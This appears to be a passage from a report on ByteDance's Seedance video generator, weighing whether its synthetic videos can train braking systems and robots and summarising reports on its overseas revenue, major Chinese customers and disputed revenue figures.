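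Physical errors in generated video matter more when training a system to brake than when training it to recognise pedestrians in fog, which mainly requires pictures that look right. To learn when to brake, a system also needs realistic stopping distances. At 72 kilometres an hour, a car needs about 29 metres to stop on a dry road and 51 metres on a wet one, assuming friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4. If Seedance generates a video of a car stopping in 29 metres on a wet road, the video may look convincing, but a system trained on it could brake 22 metres too late.

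Video also lacks some of the information a robot needs. A clip of a gripper lifting a glass doesn't show how hard the gripper squeezes or what commands its motors received. Engineers have to estimate these from the video or get them elsewhere, and the estimates are worse when objects slide or change shape implausibly.

字母AI's *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了*, published by 钛媒体, claims that robots trained on Seedance's videos adapt better to the real world, but provides no measurements. Yet it cites a June article by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who warns that people can't rely on video generators to train a robot. Li classes them as renderers, which produce convincing pictures, and separates these from simulators and planners.

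ByteDance and the partners named at launch don't seem to have published evidence that training on Seedance videos improves robots. A useful test would train one robot on real recordings and an identical one on the same recordings plus Seedance videos, then compare how often each succeeds at real tasks. Without such a test, the partnerships show only that companies are interested in synthetic video. Outside tests of Seedance 2.5 produced some failed robot videos, which is a reason for doubt, though a company could discard the bad clips and train on the rest.

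### Tencent, Bilibili and customers abroad

Customers outside China now bring in half of Seedance's revenue, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026), which summarises a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr. A person close to Volcano Engine said overseas revenue had grown almost fivefold in six months. If customers abroad accounted for more than a sixth of the total at the start of those six months, revenue in China must also have grown. Such growth could still be consistent with the drop 钛媒体 reported in September, because sales can fall for a month or two and remain well above their spring level.

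Tencent is among Seedance's three largest customers in China, and the video site Bilibili is among the ten largest. Both compete with ByteDance for viewers, and Tencent also develops its own AI models. The report doesn't cover what either company uses Seedance for.

It doesn't include revenue in absolute terms either. In June, reporters asked Tan Dai about rumours that Seedance earned more than a billion yuan a month at a 70 percent gross margin. Tan said all the circulating revenue figures were too high, 字母AI reported. A billion yuan a month would be about $1.8 billion a year, or 45 percent of the $4 billion in annualised revenue reported for all of ByteDance's large AI models in July.
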